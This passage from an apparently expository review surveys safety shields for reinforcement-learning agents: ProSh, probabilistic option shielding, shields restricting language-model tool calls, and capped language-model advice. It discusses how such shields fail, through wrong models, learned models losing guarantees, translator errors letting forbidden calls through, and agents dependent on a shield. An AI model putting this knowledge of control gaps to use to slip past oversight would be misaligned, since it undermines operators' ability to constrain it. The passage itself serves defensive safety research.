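where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount factor for costs. This limit holds whatever actions the agent or an adviser proposes, but it is only as good as the critic. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the limit, which would double a budget of 10. The proof that ProSh can also reach the best safe return covers only environments without randomness.

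The researchers ran ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three seeds. On the two running tasks, with a cost limit of 10, it stayed within the limit throughout training. On two tasks where a robot circled inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial period. On two navigation tasks with a limit of 5, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, the only other method with comparable safety, earned more reward than ProSh on one running task but almost none on the navigation tasks.

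*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, to catch dangers that a one-step check would miss. A critic learns to estimate the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each manoeuvre by that probability and rescales the results.

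This lowers the risk, but it blocks an action only if the critic gives that action no chance of being safe, so the agent's choices still depend on what the adviser says. Suppose one manoeuvre is safe 10% of the time and another is always safe. If the agent would choose the dangerous one 90% of the time without the shield, the shield reduces that to 47%. If a confident adviser raises the 90% to 99%, the agent chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 91% of the time even with the shield.

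The experiments tested the shield without an adviser. On a large street map, shielded agents whose critic learned during training had 87% fewer violations than unshielded agents choosing among the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than agents trained with a penalty for harm. On a smaller map, where the car had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move instead of making the chosen one, the method reduced violations by 75% compared with a shield that checked single steps, or by 98% if the critic had been trained beforehand. Each result is an average over ten seeds. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct safety rules and error-free sensors, and they supplied the manoeuvres themselves.

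### Objections and replies

A shield protects only against dangers in its model. Suppose the robot slips on 15% of quick steps, not the 5% in the model. The shield with a 6% threshold would still allow two quick steps, and the robot could fall on 28% of crossings instead of 10.7%. This persistent error is in the shield itself, and better advice may not reveal it. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

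The usual reply is to learn the model, but this weakens the guarantee or requires a lot of data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates with new data, and notes a trade-off between safety and exploration. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) let the agent learn a model from its own experience and use it to predict accidents. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee. A poor early model may also label every state unsafe and prevent the exploration that would correct it, so they leave the shield off at first, even though an untrained agent needs it most.

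Shields are also hard to build for environments with many possible states. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle some environments with billions of states, but Tempest is limited to small ones. Building a shield usually takes much longer than using it. Even Heck and colleagues' most demanding shield answered about 700 queries a second, or around 1.4 milliseconds per check, which is far less time than the language-model drivers needed for a decision.

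A shield can also prevent the agent from completing its task. In Heck and colleagues' corridor, a shield that allowed no avoidable risk let through only 2% of the greedy agent's choices. A higher risk limit can help, as it did with the drone in the wind, but someone then has to make a value judgment about how many accidents are acceptable.

Finally, the agent may come to depend on the shield. Könighofer and colleagues consider it an advantage that an agent doesn't need to learn what the shield already enforces, but such an agent may be dangerous if the shield fails or someone removes it. In the method used by He and colleagues, the agent receives a negative reward for violations that the shield predicts, as well as for real ones. The agent's own policy then moves away from danger, and the shield intervenes less over time. Removing the shield safely would still require evidence that the agent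 had learned enough. A low number of accidents with the shield on doesn't provide that evidence, and the rate at which the shield intervenes is more informative.

### Shields and language models

None of these studies tested a formal shield on a learning agent with a language-model adviser. The closest is *MENTOR* (2026), where the language model is itself the agent and a rule-based shield restricts its calls to travel-booking and other software tools. One version of the shield blocks a forbidden call and returns the reason as text. The other changes the token probabilities while the model is writing the call, much as a pre-shield does. A second language model translates written information into facts that the rules can use, so its mistakes could still let a forbidden action through.

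*Ask the Expert* (2026) limits a language-model adviser in a different way, in simulated network defence. The agent chooses every action itself and earns a small bonus, up to a fixed maximum, when its choice matches the advice. One wrong suggestion can therefore do little damage, but if the adviser keeps making the same error, the agent earns the bonus each time it follows the bad advice. The cap limits how much the adviser can change each reward, but it doesn't limit the probability of an accident.

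The missing test would be easy to run in Frozen Lake. With slipping turned off, as in Monteiro and colleagues' tests, a shield built from the map would prevent all falls by blocking every step into a hole.

Even with a shield, bad advice can reduce the agent's reward, and the loss depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose the shield replaces every forbidden action with standing still. If the adviser's errors are random, the agent loses a few moves and then continues. If the adviser always suggests the same step into a hole, the shield blocks it every time, and the agent stands still until the episode ends.
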